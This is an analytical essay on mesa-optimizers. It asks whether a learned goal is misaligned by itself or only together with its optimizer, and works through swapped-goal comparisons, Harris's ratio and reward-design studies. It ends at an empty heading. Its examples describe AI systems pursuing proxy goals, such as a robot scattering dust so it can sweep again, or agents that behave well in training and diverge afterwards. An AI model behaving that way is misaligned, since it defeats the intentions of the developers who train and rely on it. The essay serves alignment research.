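# Whether a mesa-objective is misaligned by itself or only together with its optimizer

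## What is a mesa-objective, and when is it called misaligned?

A mesa-objective is a goal that a trained AI system uses to choose its outputs, and it can differ from the goal that developers used to train the system. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) introduced the term and much of the vocabulary that researchers still use to discuss such differences.

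To train a machine learning model, developers specify an objective function, which scores how well the model does, and a learning algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, which adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to improve the score. Hubinger and colleagues call the learning algorithm the *base optimizer* and the objective function the *base objective*, written B from here on. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from reward, B is generally the model's expected total reward.

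"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside it. (A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation.) Gradient descent meets this definition, since it searches through settings of the parameters. A neural network could meet it too. Suppose training produces a network that predicts the results of several candidate plans and outputs the plan whose predicted result ranks highest. This network is a *mesa-optimizer*, an optimizer produced by another optimizer, and the criterion it uses to rank the plans is its mesa-objective, M. "Mesa" is the counterpart of "meta" and means "below". The mesa-optimizer is the network itself, classified by the kind of algorithm it runs, and not a small agent inside the network.

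Under this definition, only a system that searches internally has a mesa-objective, and behaviour alone does not settle whether a system does so. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the cap does no searching; a person searched through possible designs and chose that one. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish M from the *behavioural objective*, the goal that a system's behaviour makes it appear to pursue. Formally, this is the goal that perfect inverse reinforcement learning (a family of methods for inferring a reward function from behaviour) would recover. Arguably everything has a behavioural objective, even the bottle cap, if only the trivial one of behaving like a bottle cap.

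The argument that training would produce such a system rests largely on the variety of situations the model faces. A short list of rules is enough to play perfect tic-tac-toe, so a model for that game has no use for search. But suppose an environment comes in N versions, each of which needs its own policy. The base optimizer has to divide its effort among all N versions when it tunes responses in advance, whereas a model that searches at run time can direct its whole search at the version it faces. As N grows, searching at run time becomes the better use of effort. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable simplifications, and it is best taken as a reason to expect some tendency towards mesa-optimization, not as a forecast.

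### What training selects

Assume for the moment that the mesa-optimizer finds the best possible policy for its goal. Hubinger and colleagues then summarize the relation between the two objectives as one maximization nested in another:

θ* = arg max_θ E(B(π_θ))

where π_θ = arg max_π E(M(π | θ))

θ stands for the model's parameters, π for a policy and E for an expected value. In the lower line, a model with parameters θ adopts π_θ, the policy that scores highest on M. The upper line describes training, which picks the parameters whose policy scores highest on B.

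M appears only in the lower line. Training scores the policy, not M, so two models with quite different goals get the same score if they behave the same way. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a room in which pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. B rewards a lit lamp. A model whose goal is to press the button and a model whose goal is to light the lamp will both press the button as often as they can, so training on B favors neither. The room does contain evidence that separates the two goals, since the reward arrives after the delay and so must come from the lamp, but training selects models by their outputs, which are identical here.

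*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), which still uses the 2019 vocabulary, states that the two objectives only have to agree on the training data. Strictly, training doesn't require even that much. It only requires a policy that scores well on the base objective B, and a mesa-optimizer with mistaken beliefs can arrive at such a policy from a goal that has little to do with B. Hubinger and colleagues call this suboptimality alignment.

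### Robust alignment, pseudo-alignment and proxies

A mesa-optimizer is *robustly aligned* if M agrees with B across all the situations it may meet, and *pseudo-aligned* if the two agree on past training data but differ elsewhere. In the standard example, every door in the training mazes is red, and the model earns 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Pursuing "reach a door" or "reach something red" therefore earns the same reward during training. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, a model that learned to reach doors goes to a blue door, while one that learned to reach red things navigates just as reliably to a red object and earns 0 under B.

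The most intuitive way to become pseudo-aligned is to pursue a proxy for B, which Hubinger and colleagues call *proxy alignment*. In one of their examples, a cleaning robot has the goal of sweeping dusty floors as many times as possible. Sweeping cleans the floors, so the robot does well in training. This is *side-effect alignment*, in which pursuing M raises B as a by-product. If the robot later finds a way to scatter the dust back onto the floor, it will do so in order to sweep again. Another robot has the goal of getting as much dust as possible into its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest source of dust is the floor, so the robot cleans the floor. This is *instrumental alignment*, in which raising B is a means of raising M. The alignment ends if the robot discovers that it can fill the vacuum cleaner faster with soil from a potted plant.

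Both robots are special cases of one causal pattern, in which some factor X in the training environment increases both M and B. The mesa-optimizer pursues X for the sake of M, and B rises as well. X is M itself for the sweeping robot and B for the dust-collecting robot, but it can also be something else. The good behaviour lasts only while these causal links hold. *Approximate alignment* is a milder defect, in which M is roughly B but with some error because the network cannot represent B exactly.

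### "Inner alignment" has more than one meaning

Hubinger and colleagues call the task of closing the "base-mesa objective gap" the *inner alignment problem*. They contrast it with the *outer alignment problem*, which is to make B match what the programmers intended. On this usage, an inner alignment failure requires a mesa-optimizer, because without an internal search there is no M, and so no gap between M and B.

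Other people use the phrase more broadly. This use goes back to *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019), a short note by one of the 2019 co-authors. Mikulik pointed out that a mesa-optimizer can score badly on B in a new situation either because it breaks or because it competently achieves some other objective. He proposed splitting robustness into two axes, roughly capabilities and alignment, and observed that more robust capabilities are welcome only if alignment is equally robust. A confused robot is often preferable to a competent one with the wrong goal. He also conceded that there was no obvious way to measure robustness on either axis.

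*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) takes up this distinction and uses "goal misgeneralization" for the dangerous case, in which an agent keeps its capabilities outside the training distribution but pursues the wrong goal. For instance, it might skillfully avoid obstacles on its way to the wrong place. This definition doesn't mention internal search. Hubinger has since adopted a loose version of the phrase. His *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) describes inner alignment as ensuring that models "don't generalize in misaligned ways", but immediately adds that they should behave well for the right reasons, which depends on what happens inside the model.

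The two usages classify some cases differently. If a network runs on learned habits, with no search, and skilfully navigates to the wrong place, the broad usage counts this as an inner alignment failure. The 2019 usage does not, because the network has no mesa-objective to be misaligned. A mesa-optimizer whose M is badly wrong, but which cannot plan effectively in any unfamiliar setting, is misaligned on the 2019 usage. The broad usage counts this as only a capability failure, because the system never pursues the wrong goal competently. The broad usage therefore makes competence part of the definition, which the 2019 usage appears not to do.

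"Inner misalignment" has at least one other meaning. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) notes that some writers use it for the difference between the ideal solution to a training problem and the model that training actually produces. In this sense, an image classifier that mistakes a cat for a dog is inner misaligned. This usage is far removed from mesa-objectives, since it compares whole models without reference to goals.

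### Separating the goal from the optimizer

To ask exactly what is misaligned, it helps to separate a mesa-optimizer's goal from the rest of it, which consists of a search procedure, beliefs about the world and a budget of computing resources. We can call the rest the optimizer, P. Running P with the mesa-objective, M, gives the combined system (P, M), and running it with the base objective, B, gives (P, B). *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, a later forum post, makes nearly the same distinction. It separates whether the best policy for the mesa-objective would be good for humans from how well the system pursues that objective, which it proposes to call "inner robustness".

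The nested maximizations above leave out P because they assume that the mesa-optimizer computes an optimal policy, so limits on its skill, knowledge or time don't need to be specified. Without this assumption, the lower line changes, and the policy is whatever P finds when it searches using M as its objective. The parameters θ determine both P and M, and training scores the output they produce together.

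Is "misaligned" a property of M, or of (P, M)? Suppose two models in the maze with the blue doors both have the goal of reaching red things. One has a capable P, so it walks to a red object every time and scores zero on B. The other has a P so poor that it wanders at random, so it sometimes goes through a blue door and scores higher on B. If misalignment is a property of goals, both models are equally misaligned, and the incompetent one is merely harmless for now. The natural reply is that training uses B to score policies, and M has no policy to score until some P acts on it.

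*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) does not quite settle whether misalignment belongs to the mesa-objective alone or to the mesa-objective together with its optimizer. The main text defines robustly aligned mesa-optimizers as those with mesa-objectives that "robustly agree with the base objective across distributions", which is a condition on the objective alone. The glossary's condition is that the mesa-optimizer "robustly optimizes for the base objective across distributions", and a system with the right goal but hopeless planning arguably fails it. Elsewhere, Hubinger and colleagues allow that a robustly aligned system can make mistakes with bad results, so they probably meant the objective alone. Hubinger's 2020 definitions, in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, also lean towards this reading, because they refer to the policy that would be optimal for the mesa-objective.

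All of this assumes that a model divides into P and M, and in only one way. Daniel Filan raised a problem for that assumption when he interviewed Hubinger on the podcast AXRP in 2021. Imagine a maze-solving program with a variable called "my_utility", set to the length of the path, and another called "my_maximizer", mistakenly set to a function that minimizes. The program finds the shortest path. Going by the variable names, it has a terrible goal and a terrible optimizer, which cancel out. Hubinger answered that the real mesa-objective is the negative of the stated one, so the program has the goal of finding short paths and is good at it. That is surely the more useful description, but the code is the same under both. M alone is judged misaligned under the first description and aligned under the second, while the judgement about the pair does not change.

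Researchers dispute whether present-day models have any such division. Hubinger told Filan that he had "no idea" how often trained networks are mesa-optimizers, and guessed that most at the time were not. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) has since claimed that a small network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban is a mesa-optimizer, but it calls the question of whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal unresolved. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports that language models encode upcoming sub-goals in a way that is separable from the particular words or code that carry them out. This is suggestive, but it falls well short of a single goal that governs a search. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), the field still has no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems.

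## What does swapping the goal measure?

Suppose that a mesa-optimizer does divide cleanly into an optimizer P and a mesa-objective M. There is then an obvious way to test M: take it out, put the base objective B in its place, run the same optimizer again, and see how much the results improve by the standard of B. This is the *swapped-goal comparison*. Write V_B(P, G) for the expected B-score when optimizer P pursues goal G. The *swap gap* is then

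D(P) = V_B(P, B) − V_B(P, M)

The first term is the score the system would get with the training goal, and the second is its score as it stands. If D(P) is positive, the system scored lower with M than it would have with B, but the difference may not measure how misaligned M is.

The comparison is attractive because it changes only one thing. A simpler measure is regret, the B-score of the best available policy minus the B-score of the policy actually followed. But regret charges the goal with every failing of the optimizer. A cleaning robot with exactly the right goal and a broken camera has high regret. Writing V_B* for the best available score, we can split regret into two parts:

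regret of (P, M) = [V_B* − V_B(P, B)] + D(P)

The bracketed term is what P would lose even with the right goal, so it includes the loss caused by the broken camera. D(P) is the remaining loss. If M and B are the same function, the two runs have the same expected score, so D(P) is zero however bad P is.

People who learn reward functions from human data need something like this baseline. A reward function is a goal in numerical form, which a reinforcement learning algorithm trains an agent to maximize. The usual way to check a learned reward is to train an agent on it and watch what it does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method and point out that it produces false negatives, because the learned reward may match the user's preferences perfectly while the training algorithm fails to optimize it. The rollout method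 estimates only V_B(P, M), and a low value could result from either the learned reward or the training algorithm. When the true reward is known, a second training run on it shows how well the same algorithm does with the right goal.

The second run helps less with the false positives that Gleave and colleagues describe. Suppose a user ranks three states, and the learned reward has the top one right but the other two in the wrong order. An agent trained on either reward goes to the top state, so the swap gap is zero. If the top state later becomes unreachable, the agent with the learned reward goes to the state the user likes least. D(P) therefore depends on the environment of the two runs, as pseudo-alignment does. It also depends on P, which is more of a problem because the comparison was supposed to hold P fixed.

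### An example with three actions

An agent chooses one of three actions, each leading to one outcome. The base objective and the mesa-objective score the outcomes as follows.

| Action | Outcome | B-score | M-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | y | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | z | 0 | 10 |

M ranks the outcomes in exactly the opposite order to B, so if any goal deserves to be called misaligned, this one does.

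A perfect optimizer knows what each action does and picks the best one for its goal. With B as its goal, it takes action 1, gets x and scores 10 on B. With M as its goal, it takes action 3, gets z and scores 0 on B. The swap gap is 10 − 0 = 10.

Now suppose an optimizer reasons just as well but wrongly predicts that actions 1 and 3 have each other's effects. With B as its goal, it tries to get x, so it takes action 3, gets z and scores 0. With M as its goal, it tries to get z, so it takes action 1, gets x and scores 10. The swap gap is 0 − 10 = −10.

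An optimizer that acts at random doesn't use its goal. Its expected B-score is (10 + 6 + 0)/3, or about 5.3, whichever goal we install, so its swap gap is 0.

A less extreme case is an optimizer that knows what the actions do but considers only the first two. With B it takes action 1 and scores 10. With M it takes action 2, since 5 is more than 0, and scores 6, so the gap is 4.

| Optimizer | B-score when pursuing B | B-score when pursuing M | D(P) |
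|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Believes actions 1 and 3 have each other's effects | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| Acts at random | 5.3 | 5.3 | 0 |
| Considers only actions 1 and 2 | 10 | 6 | 4 |

B-scores in this example run from 0 to 10, so every swap gap lies between −10 and 10. The same pair of goals has produced both ends of that range and two values in between. Other optimizers can produce the rest. For example, if a random action replaces the perfect optimizer's choice with probability s, the gap becomes 10(1 − s). So D(P) depends on the optimizer as well as on M and B.

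The gap of −10 is the most misleading of these values because, taken alone, it suggests that M is a better goal than B by B's own standard. While the optimizer holds its mistaken beliefs, the system does score higher on B with M as its goal, and training on B would favor M. This is an extreme case of suboptimality alignment. Once the optimizer learns what actions 1 and 3 really do, the B-score of (P, M) drops from 10 to 0.

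A gap of zero can mean either that the goals agree wherever it matters or that P makes so little use of any goal that swapping them has no effect. We therefore can't tell from the gap alone whether a goal is harmless or the system is just too weak to pursue a harmful one.

### Why holding the optimizer fixed does not remove its influence

A good experiment changes one factor and holds everything else constant, but its result only establishes the effect of that factor under those conditions. Suppose a farmer plants two varieties of wheat in the same wet field, and the first yields more. The comparison is fair, but the second variety may still yield more in a dry field.

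The optimizer's influence would cancel if goal and optimizer made separate contributions to the score. Suppose we could write

V_B(P, G) = a(P) + b(G)

where a(P) depends only on the optimizer and b(G) only on the goal. Then D(P) would equal b(B) − b(M). The term a(P) would drop out, and every optimizer would give the same gap. The three-action example rules this out. Replacing the perfect optimizer with the one that has mistaken beliefs lowers the score by 10 if the goal is B and raises it by 10 if the goal is M. No single number a(P) can do both. Statisticians call this an interaction: the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other.

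We should expect an interaction here, because a goal affects the world only through an optimizer. P generates some options, predicts their results and uses the goal to rank the predictions. If M and B value an outcome differently, that difference has no effect when P never generates an action that leads to the outcome, and it affects P's choice in the wrong way when P's predictions are wrong. Requiring a perfect P would at least remove the wrong predictions, but it has its own difficulties.

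Even a goal that ranks every outcome exactly as B does can have a nonzero swap gap. Suppose the new goal is B divided by two, so that x, y and z score 5, 3 and 0. No perfect optimizer would behave differently with this goal. But an optimizer might save effort by checking action 3, then 2, then 1, and taking the first whose outcome scores at least 5. With B, it rejects action 3 and takes action 2, which scores 6. With the halved goal, action 2 scores only 3, so it moves on and takes action 1, which scores 10 on B. The gap is 6 − 10 = −4, and it comes entirely from how this optimizer uses the scores. It would be strange to conclude that the halved goal is better than B.

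### Interaction in trained agents

The effect also appears outside invented examples. Gleave and colleagues trained agents in a simulated maze, where a point must travel around a wall to a goal. They trained some agents on the true reward and others on rewards learned by various algorithms. They then scored all the agents by the true reward, averaging over nine training runs. This amounts to a swapped-goal comparison with a reinforcement learning algorithm as P. Agents trained on the true reward scored −5.19, where higher is better. Those trained on a reward learned by regression on labels scored −5.47, a swap gap of about 0.3. Those trained on a reward from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which learns a reward function from demonstrations, scored −27.3, a gap of about 22.

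On these figures, the AIRL reward is a very bad goal, but the policy that AIRL trains while learning the reward scored −5.43, almost as well as the agents with the true reward. A second version of AIRL showed the same pattern, with −5.05 for the policy trained alongside the reward and −30.7 for agents trained on it from scratch. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards are reasonable on the moves the accompanying policy makes but fail on the different moves a new learner makes. The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of swapping the goal, because the accompanying policy learned from a reward that was still changing, and the experiment includes no policy trained on the true reward in the same way. Still, scores as different as −5.43 and −27.3 make it hard to assign the AIRL reward a single degree of misalignment.

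The same experiment included a reward designed to be deceptive. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot, where it gives more reward than the real goal does. Agents trained on it scored −30.4, a gap of about 25. But random exploration rarely reaches that spot, and an agent that never found it would receive exactly the true reward at every step. The gap therefore depends on how well the learner explores, and a better explorer would make it larger.

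*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) draws a stricter lesson from the difference between old and new learners. If a learned reward works only for the agent that was trained alongside it, and a randomly initialized agent trained on the same reward misbehaves, then on this view the method has not really learned a reward function. At most, it has learned a policy and used a reward function along the way. A goal must therefore work for more than one optimizer before it gets credit for the result. That standard seems right to me for reward learning, where engineers may want to reuse the reward. But accepting it also means conceding the point at issue, that success with one optimizer is not enough to show that the goal itself is good.

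*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves a related result for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a language model learns from a reward model that scores its outputs. The result compares two reward models. Each gives a high score to a single output and the same low score to everything else. They favor different outputs, but both outputs are very good by the true reward. Some of the initial language models almost never produce the first output, and others almost never produce the second. A language model that almost never produces the high-scoring output nearly always gets the same low score, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Each reward model is therefore a better teacher for the language models that already sometimes produce its high-scoring output. In the theorem, all the initial models have the same expected true reward, so the result doesn't depend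 on some of them being better at the start.

If P is the initial language model together with its training algorithm, the theorem means that which of two goals has the smaller swap gap can depend on P. So D(P) doesn't even rank goals consistently from better to worse. In all these cases, an outside algorithm trains on a reward, whereas a mesa-optimizer uses its goal as it plans. But the goal and the optimizer interact for the same reason in both cases, because the goal matters only for the options that the optimizer reaches.

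### Harris's ratio

Edouard Harris tried a different way of separating skill from goal in a 2020 forum post, *Defining capability and alignment in gradient descent*. He divided progress on the base objective by progress on the mesa-objective instead of subtracting one score from another.

He first defined the *capability* of an optimizer as its long-run average improvement on an objective:

C = lim(T→∞) (1/T) Σ [L(t) − L(0)], summed over t = 1, …, T

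L(t) is the value of the objective after t steps. Harris had in mind a loss, where lower is better, so a successful optimizer has a negative C. One commenter asked why he averaged over the whole run instead of dividing the final improvement, L(T) − L(0), by T. Harris replied that that quotient would go to zero for any loss that levels off, however low it gets. The average approaches the total improvement.

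He then defined *alignment* as a ratio, where G is the mesa-objective:

α = lim(T→∞) Σ [L(t) − L(0)] / Σ [G(t) − G(0)]

α is the capability on the base objective divided by the capability on the mesa-objective, provided both are finite and the latter is not zero. Rearranged, the formula resembles a rule for delegation, in which what you get from a subordinate is their skill at pursuing their own goals multiplied by how well those goals fit yours. Rohin Shah, who summarized the post for the Alignment Newsletter, described α as how much progress on the mesa-objective also causes progress on the base objective. "Causes" is a little strong, because the formula only compares two totals from the same run, and something else could have improved both.

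Harris applied these definitions to an unusual cast. In his example, the base optimizer is the person who designs the network, and gradient descent, the base optimizer of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, is the mesa-optimizer. The network, a simple language model, is only the product. The designer wants a low loss L, which measures how badly the network predicts the next word. Gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to the slope of L with respect to that parameter, and stops when every slope is zero. Harris concluded that its true objective was to minimize the sum of the sizes of the slopes:

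G = Σ |∂L/∂θ_j|, summed over all parameters θ_j

Harris compared two runs that differ only in their starting parameters. One ends at the lowest possible loss, and the other gets stuck at a local minimum, a point lower than its surroundings but not the lowest overall. Both runs bring every slope to zero, so they are equally capable at minimizing G. The run that reached the lowest loss did more for the designer, and Harris called it better aligned. As an invented example, suppose both runs start with L = 5 and G = 10 and end with G = 0. If the first ends at L = 1, its α is (1 − 5)/(0 − 10) = 0.4, and if the second ends at L = 3, its α is 0.2.

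But the goals L and G are the same functions in both runs. Only the starting point differs, and it belongs to the optimizer. A ratio that doubles when the starting point changes describes the combined system, just as D(P) does.

Harris's other comparison was supposed to isolate capability. He took the run that reached the lowest loss and changed only its learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The original run takes smaller and smaller steps and settles at the minimum. With a constant learning rate, the run circles the minimum without settling and does worse on both L and G. Harris described this as a shortfall in capability, but his ratio, α, also changes. If the circling run averages L = 1.2 and G = 2, its α is (1.2 − 5)/(2 − 10) = 0.475, which is higher than the 0.4 of the run that settled. The increase doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Near the minimum of a smooth loss,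 the slope grows in proportion to the distance from the minimum, while the extra loss grows only with the square of that distance. Circling close to the minimum therefore raises G proportionally more than L, which makes the less capable optimizer look better aligned.

On Harris's definitions, adding neurons to a network need not make training more capable, though engineers usually think it does. Gradient descent may bring the slopes to zero equally well in a small network and a large one, so the benefit of the larger network counts as better alignment instead. This follows from his choice of G, and it shows that whether an improvement counts as capability or alignment can depend on where one draws the line between the optimizer and its goal.

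In the comments, one reader doubted that G was the real objective and suggested looking for the stable equilibria of the process, the points to which it returns after a small push. Harris conceded that G was not unique, since multiplying an objective by a positive number leaves it the same for most purposes. But rescaling G changes the ratio α. Multiplying G by ten turns an α of 0.4 into 0.04, so α has no fixed meaning until someone chooses a scale for the mesa-objective. The swap gap is better in this respect because it scores both runs in units of B.

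His second concession was that the form he had given for G was wrong. At the top of a hill in the loss, every slope is zero, so G is as low as it can be. But if the parameters start slightly to one side of the top, gradient descent moves them downhill, where the slopes are steeper, and G rises. Gradient descent therefore isn't minimizing G. The mistake doesn't refute the ratio, which could use another mesa-objective, but it shows how easily one can misidentify the goal of even a very simple optimizer whose every step is known.

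The ratio has one advantage over the swap gap, which is that its sign stays the same when the optimizer has mistaken beliefs. To adapt it to the three actions, where higher scores are better, we can measure progress from outcome y, where B is 6 and M is 5. A perfect optimizer pursuing M moves to z, so B falls by 6 while M rises by 5, and the ratio is −6/5 = −1.2. The optimizer with mistaken beliefs moves to x, so B rises by 4 while M falls by 5, and the ratio is 4/(−5) = −0.8. Both ratios are negative, which correctly reflects the conflict between the goals, whereas the swap gap went from 10 to −10. But the ratios still differ although the goals are the same. The random optimizer makes no expected progress on M from y, so its ratio is undefined. The ratio alone also doesn't show that one system lost 6 points on B and the other gained 4.

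The definitions are also limited to behavior in the infinite long run, as Shah noted and Harris discussed. A system could do terrible things and still score extremely well if it eventually put them right. Harris called this weak alignment and suggested that a stronger notion should also cover the next N steps.

Harris's post also contains a comparison similar to the swapped-goal one. In his terms, an optimizer's capability *generalizes* to a new objective if replacing only its objective leaves its capability about the same. This swap tests P, since it scores each run by the goal pursued in that run, while D(P) scores both runs by B. For alignment, Harris proposed calling a mesa-optimizer inner-aligned if α stays high across the variations in data that either optimizer can be expected to encounter, rather than relying on a single value of α. This test is stricter than one swap with one P,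 but the result depends on which variations we include.

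## When does the wrong goal produce the better outcome?

In the three-action example, an optimizer with mistaken beliefs scored higher on B when it pursued the opposite goal. Researchers in machine learning, biology and economics have also described agents that serve an objective better by pursuing a different one. They attribute the advantage to one of three causes, which are false beliefs, limits on computation or information, and the reactions of other agents. What would make the advantage disappear depends on which cause is responsible.

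### False beliefs

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate suboptimality alignment, in which a wrong goal does well in training because of a defect in the optimizer, with a cleaning robot whose goal is to minimize the total amount of stuff in existence. The robot wrongly believes that cleaning up dirt destroys it, so it cleans the room and scores well in training. Because the dirt still exists elsewhere, the robot makes no progress on its own goal. With accurate beliefs it would have left the dirt alone, and training would have selected against it.

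If the robot later learns what happens to the dirt, it stops cleaning, because cleaning no longer appears to serve its goal. Hubinger and colleagues end the example there, but a robot with this goal would presumably look for something that does destroy things.

The robot's swap gap is about zero, not negative. If we replace its goal with a clean room and leave its beliefs alone, it still cleans, because it can see the floor getting cleaner despite its mistake about where the dirt goes. For the gap to be negative, the false beliefs must hinder the pursuit of B more than the pursuit of M. Suppose the robot also believes, wrongly, that new dust settles the moment it finishes cleaning. If it wants a clean floor, it sees no point in starting, but if it wants less stuff in existence, it cleans all day, so the wrong goal produces the cleaner room.

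Hubinger and colleagues also give a case that involves no false belief. A simple strategy for achieving the mesa-objective happens to be good for the base objective, but a complicated one isn't. The mesa-optimizer uses the simple strategy, and so behaves well, until it has run long enough to discover the complicated one.

### Limited computation and information

In reinforcement learning, the same reward usually both measures how well an agent has done and guides its learning. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave these jobs to two different functions. They took a particular learning agent, a range of environments and a fitness function that scores the agent's whole history. They then asked which reward the agent should learn from if the aim is high fitness. The *optimal reward* is the one whose pursuit by this agent gives the highest expected fitness. With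 the designer's objective as B, we can write it as

M* = arg max_G V_B(P, G)

where G ranges over the goals the designer could install. Since P appears in the definition, two agents in the same environment can have different optimal rewards. And if B is one of the available goals, M* can never do worse than B, so its swap gap is zero or negative by definition. Whether the gap is ever far below zero is a matter for experiment.

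Singh and colleagues simulated an animal in a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The animal gains a point of fitness for each step on which it isn't hungry, and a meal relieves hunger for one step. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty animal can't eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Many produced more fitness than any reward based on fitness alone, and all of these penalized thirst. The best gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, so thirst lowered a hungry animal's reward by 0.04. Rewards that made relief from thirst too attractive kept the animal from eating often enough.

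An animal rewarded only for eating can in principle learn that water is useful, but it has to connect each drink with meals that come many steps later. The thirst penalty gives it immediate feedback. However, Singh and colleagues paired each reward with the learning and exploration rates that suited it best, so they compared goals across a small family of optimizers rather than with a single fixed P.

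Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, varied the agent's limits directly. Their agent is a bird that hunts worms in three dead-end corridors. When it eats a worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible, so B gives 1 for each worm and 0 otherwise. The alternative goals add a reward for novelty. If the bird last took an action in its current position c steps ago, taking it again adds 1 − 1/c times an adjustable weight. An action it took on the previous step adds nothing, and one it hasn't taken for a long time adds almost the full weight.

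In one experiment, the bird can see the worm, which may be up to 8 steps away, but can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead, from 0 to 9. A bird that plans 3 steps ahead and cares only about worms has no preference among its actions when the worm is 5 steps away, so it wanders at random. A bird that also cares about novelty explores systematically and gets within range sooner. For each planning depth, Sorg and colleagues searched for the best combination of the two rewards and compared it with the designer's reward over 200 trials. At depth 0, the choice of reward made no difference because the bird ignores its reward and acts at random. At depth 8 and above, the bird with the designer's reward was already optimal, so no other goal could do better. A different goal helped only at the depths in between, in some cases by at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

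The second limit tested was on what the bird can observe. This bird can plan any number of steps ahead, but it can't see a worm until it is on the same square, and its planner doesn't keep track of where it has already looked. The figures below convert the reported averages per step into worms eaten over a run of 200,000 steps.

| Agent | Worms eaten per run |
|---|---|
| Acts at random | 1,200 |
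| Limited bird, worms as its only goal | 1.7 |
| Limited bird, best mixture of worms and novelty | 14,900 |
| Bird that keeps track of the places it has checked | 23,060 |

The swap gap for the limited bird is about −14,900 worms. In the best mixture, the weight on novelty was 0.989 and the weight on worms was 0.147. The bird gets far more worms when its goal is mostly to do what it hasn't done lately than when its only goal is to get worms. With the worms-only goal, it does much worse than chance.

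Judging by its total of 1.7, the single-minded bird finds a worm or two and then gets stuck. It has learned that worms turn up where it last ate, but the next worm is always somewhere else. In the bird's model, each return visit is a fresh chance to find a worm, so it probably keeps going back unless it is drawn to novelty.

Novelty may change more than the goal, though. Computing the novelty reward requires a memory of when the bird last took each action in each position, which is close to the information its planner lacks. If we count this memory as part of the goal, a better goal made up for a poor optimizer. If we count it as part of the optimizer, the swap also changed P, and the comparison no longer isolates the goal.

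In another environment, the direct route to food passes through a dark room that covers two squares, which the bird's sensors can't tell apart. With food as its only goal, the bird keeps entering the room and coming out on the same side, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other. It averages 0.0138 worms per step. The best alternative goal penalizes the bird for being in places where its predictions often fail, so it takes the long way round and averages 0.0895, close to the 0.0903 that is the best possible for any agent that avoids the room. A reward that Sorg and colleagues tuned in a different environment, where a fan blows the bird off course, worked just as well in the dark room. A goal can apparently compensate for an agent's weakness in more than one environment.

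These are small, simple worlds, and the experimenters chose the features of the alternative rewards to address the agents' known limits. The results show that a large negative gap is possible, but not how often training would produce one without such help. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a goal other than the designer's.

### Recent work on reward design

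Later researchers have looked for better ways to find such rewards than trying thousands of them. In *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) use two nested searches. The inner one trains a policy on an adjustable reward, and the outer one adjusts the reward so that the resulting policy scores well on the designer's original reward. A popular family of learning algorithms follows an estimate that isn't the true gradient of any objective, and this can lead to poor policies. Gupta and colleagues prove that modifying both the reward and the rate for discounting later rewards can correct this error exactly, so that the algorithm computes the same update an unbiased one would compute from the original reward.

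The reward a learner needs also changes as it learns. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) studies rewards that a designer recomputes for the learner's current policy. In one derivation, the learner starts by choosing among all its actions at random. The designer gives the lowest possible reward to the worst action and the highest possible reward to every other action. Once the learner drops the worst action, the designer also gives the lowest reward to the second worst, and so on. The initial reward would be a bad permanent goal because it gives nearly every action the highest reward. But it is useful for one update, after which the learner needs a different reward.

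*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) reports that an added reward can help or harm the same learning algorithm. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. With only the task reward, it learned to do this in 11 of 20 training runs. It succeeded in all 20 runs when Metoyer added a reward for satisfying three artificial needs, which the agent meets by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. This benefit probably comes from rewarding useful steps such as picking up the key, because Metoyer found no benefit to exploration beyond that. But when the agent could also reset all its needs with one action, the same kind of added reward led to success in only 1 of 20 runs.

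Metoyer's later calculations suggest that the agent failed because of its learning algorithm, not because it had found an easy way to earn the reward. On each of 200 sampled layouts, some route that completes the task earns more total reward than any policy that fails to complete it, however often that policy uses the reset. A perfect optimizer would reset its needs once or twice and still reach the goal. The learning algorithm didn't find this policy, and the agent's behavior stayed close to random. Subtracting 0.1 from the reward for each reset restored success in every run. In a simplified version of the task, the best policy reaches the goal with or without this penalty, so the penalty seems to help the agent learn but isn't needed to correct the reward's optimum. This is the reverse of the cleaning robot's situation, because the goal here is harmless with a perfect optimizer but disastrous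 with the actual one.

Other work treats any difference between the agent's goal and the designer's as a defect. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models an agent that optimizes an approximation of the designer's preferences because the preferences are too complex to specify exactly. That is surely a common reason for the difference. But the experiments with birds and worms imply that a designer who could specify the preferences exactly might still get a better outcome by giving a limited agent a different goal.

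### Why evolution might not produce creatures that want fitness

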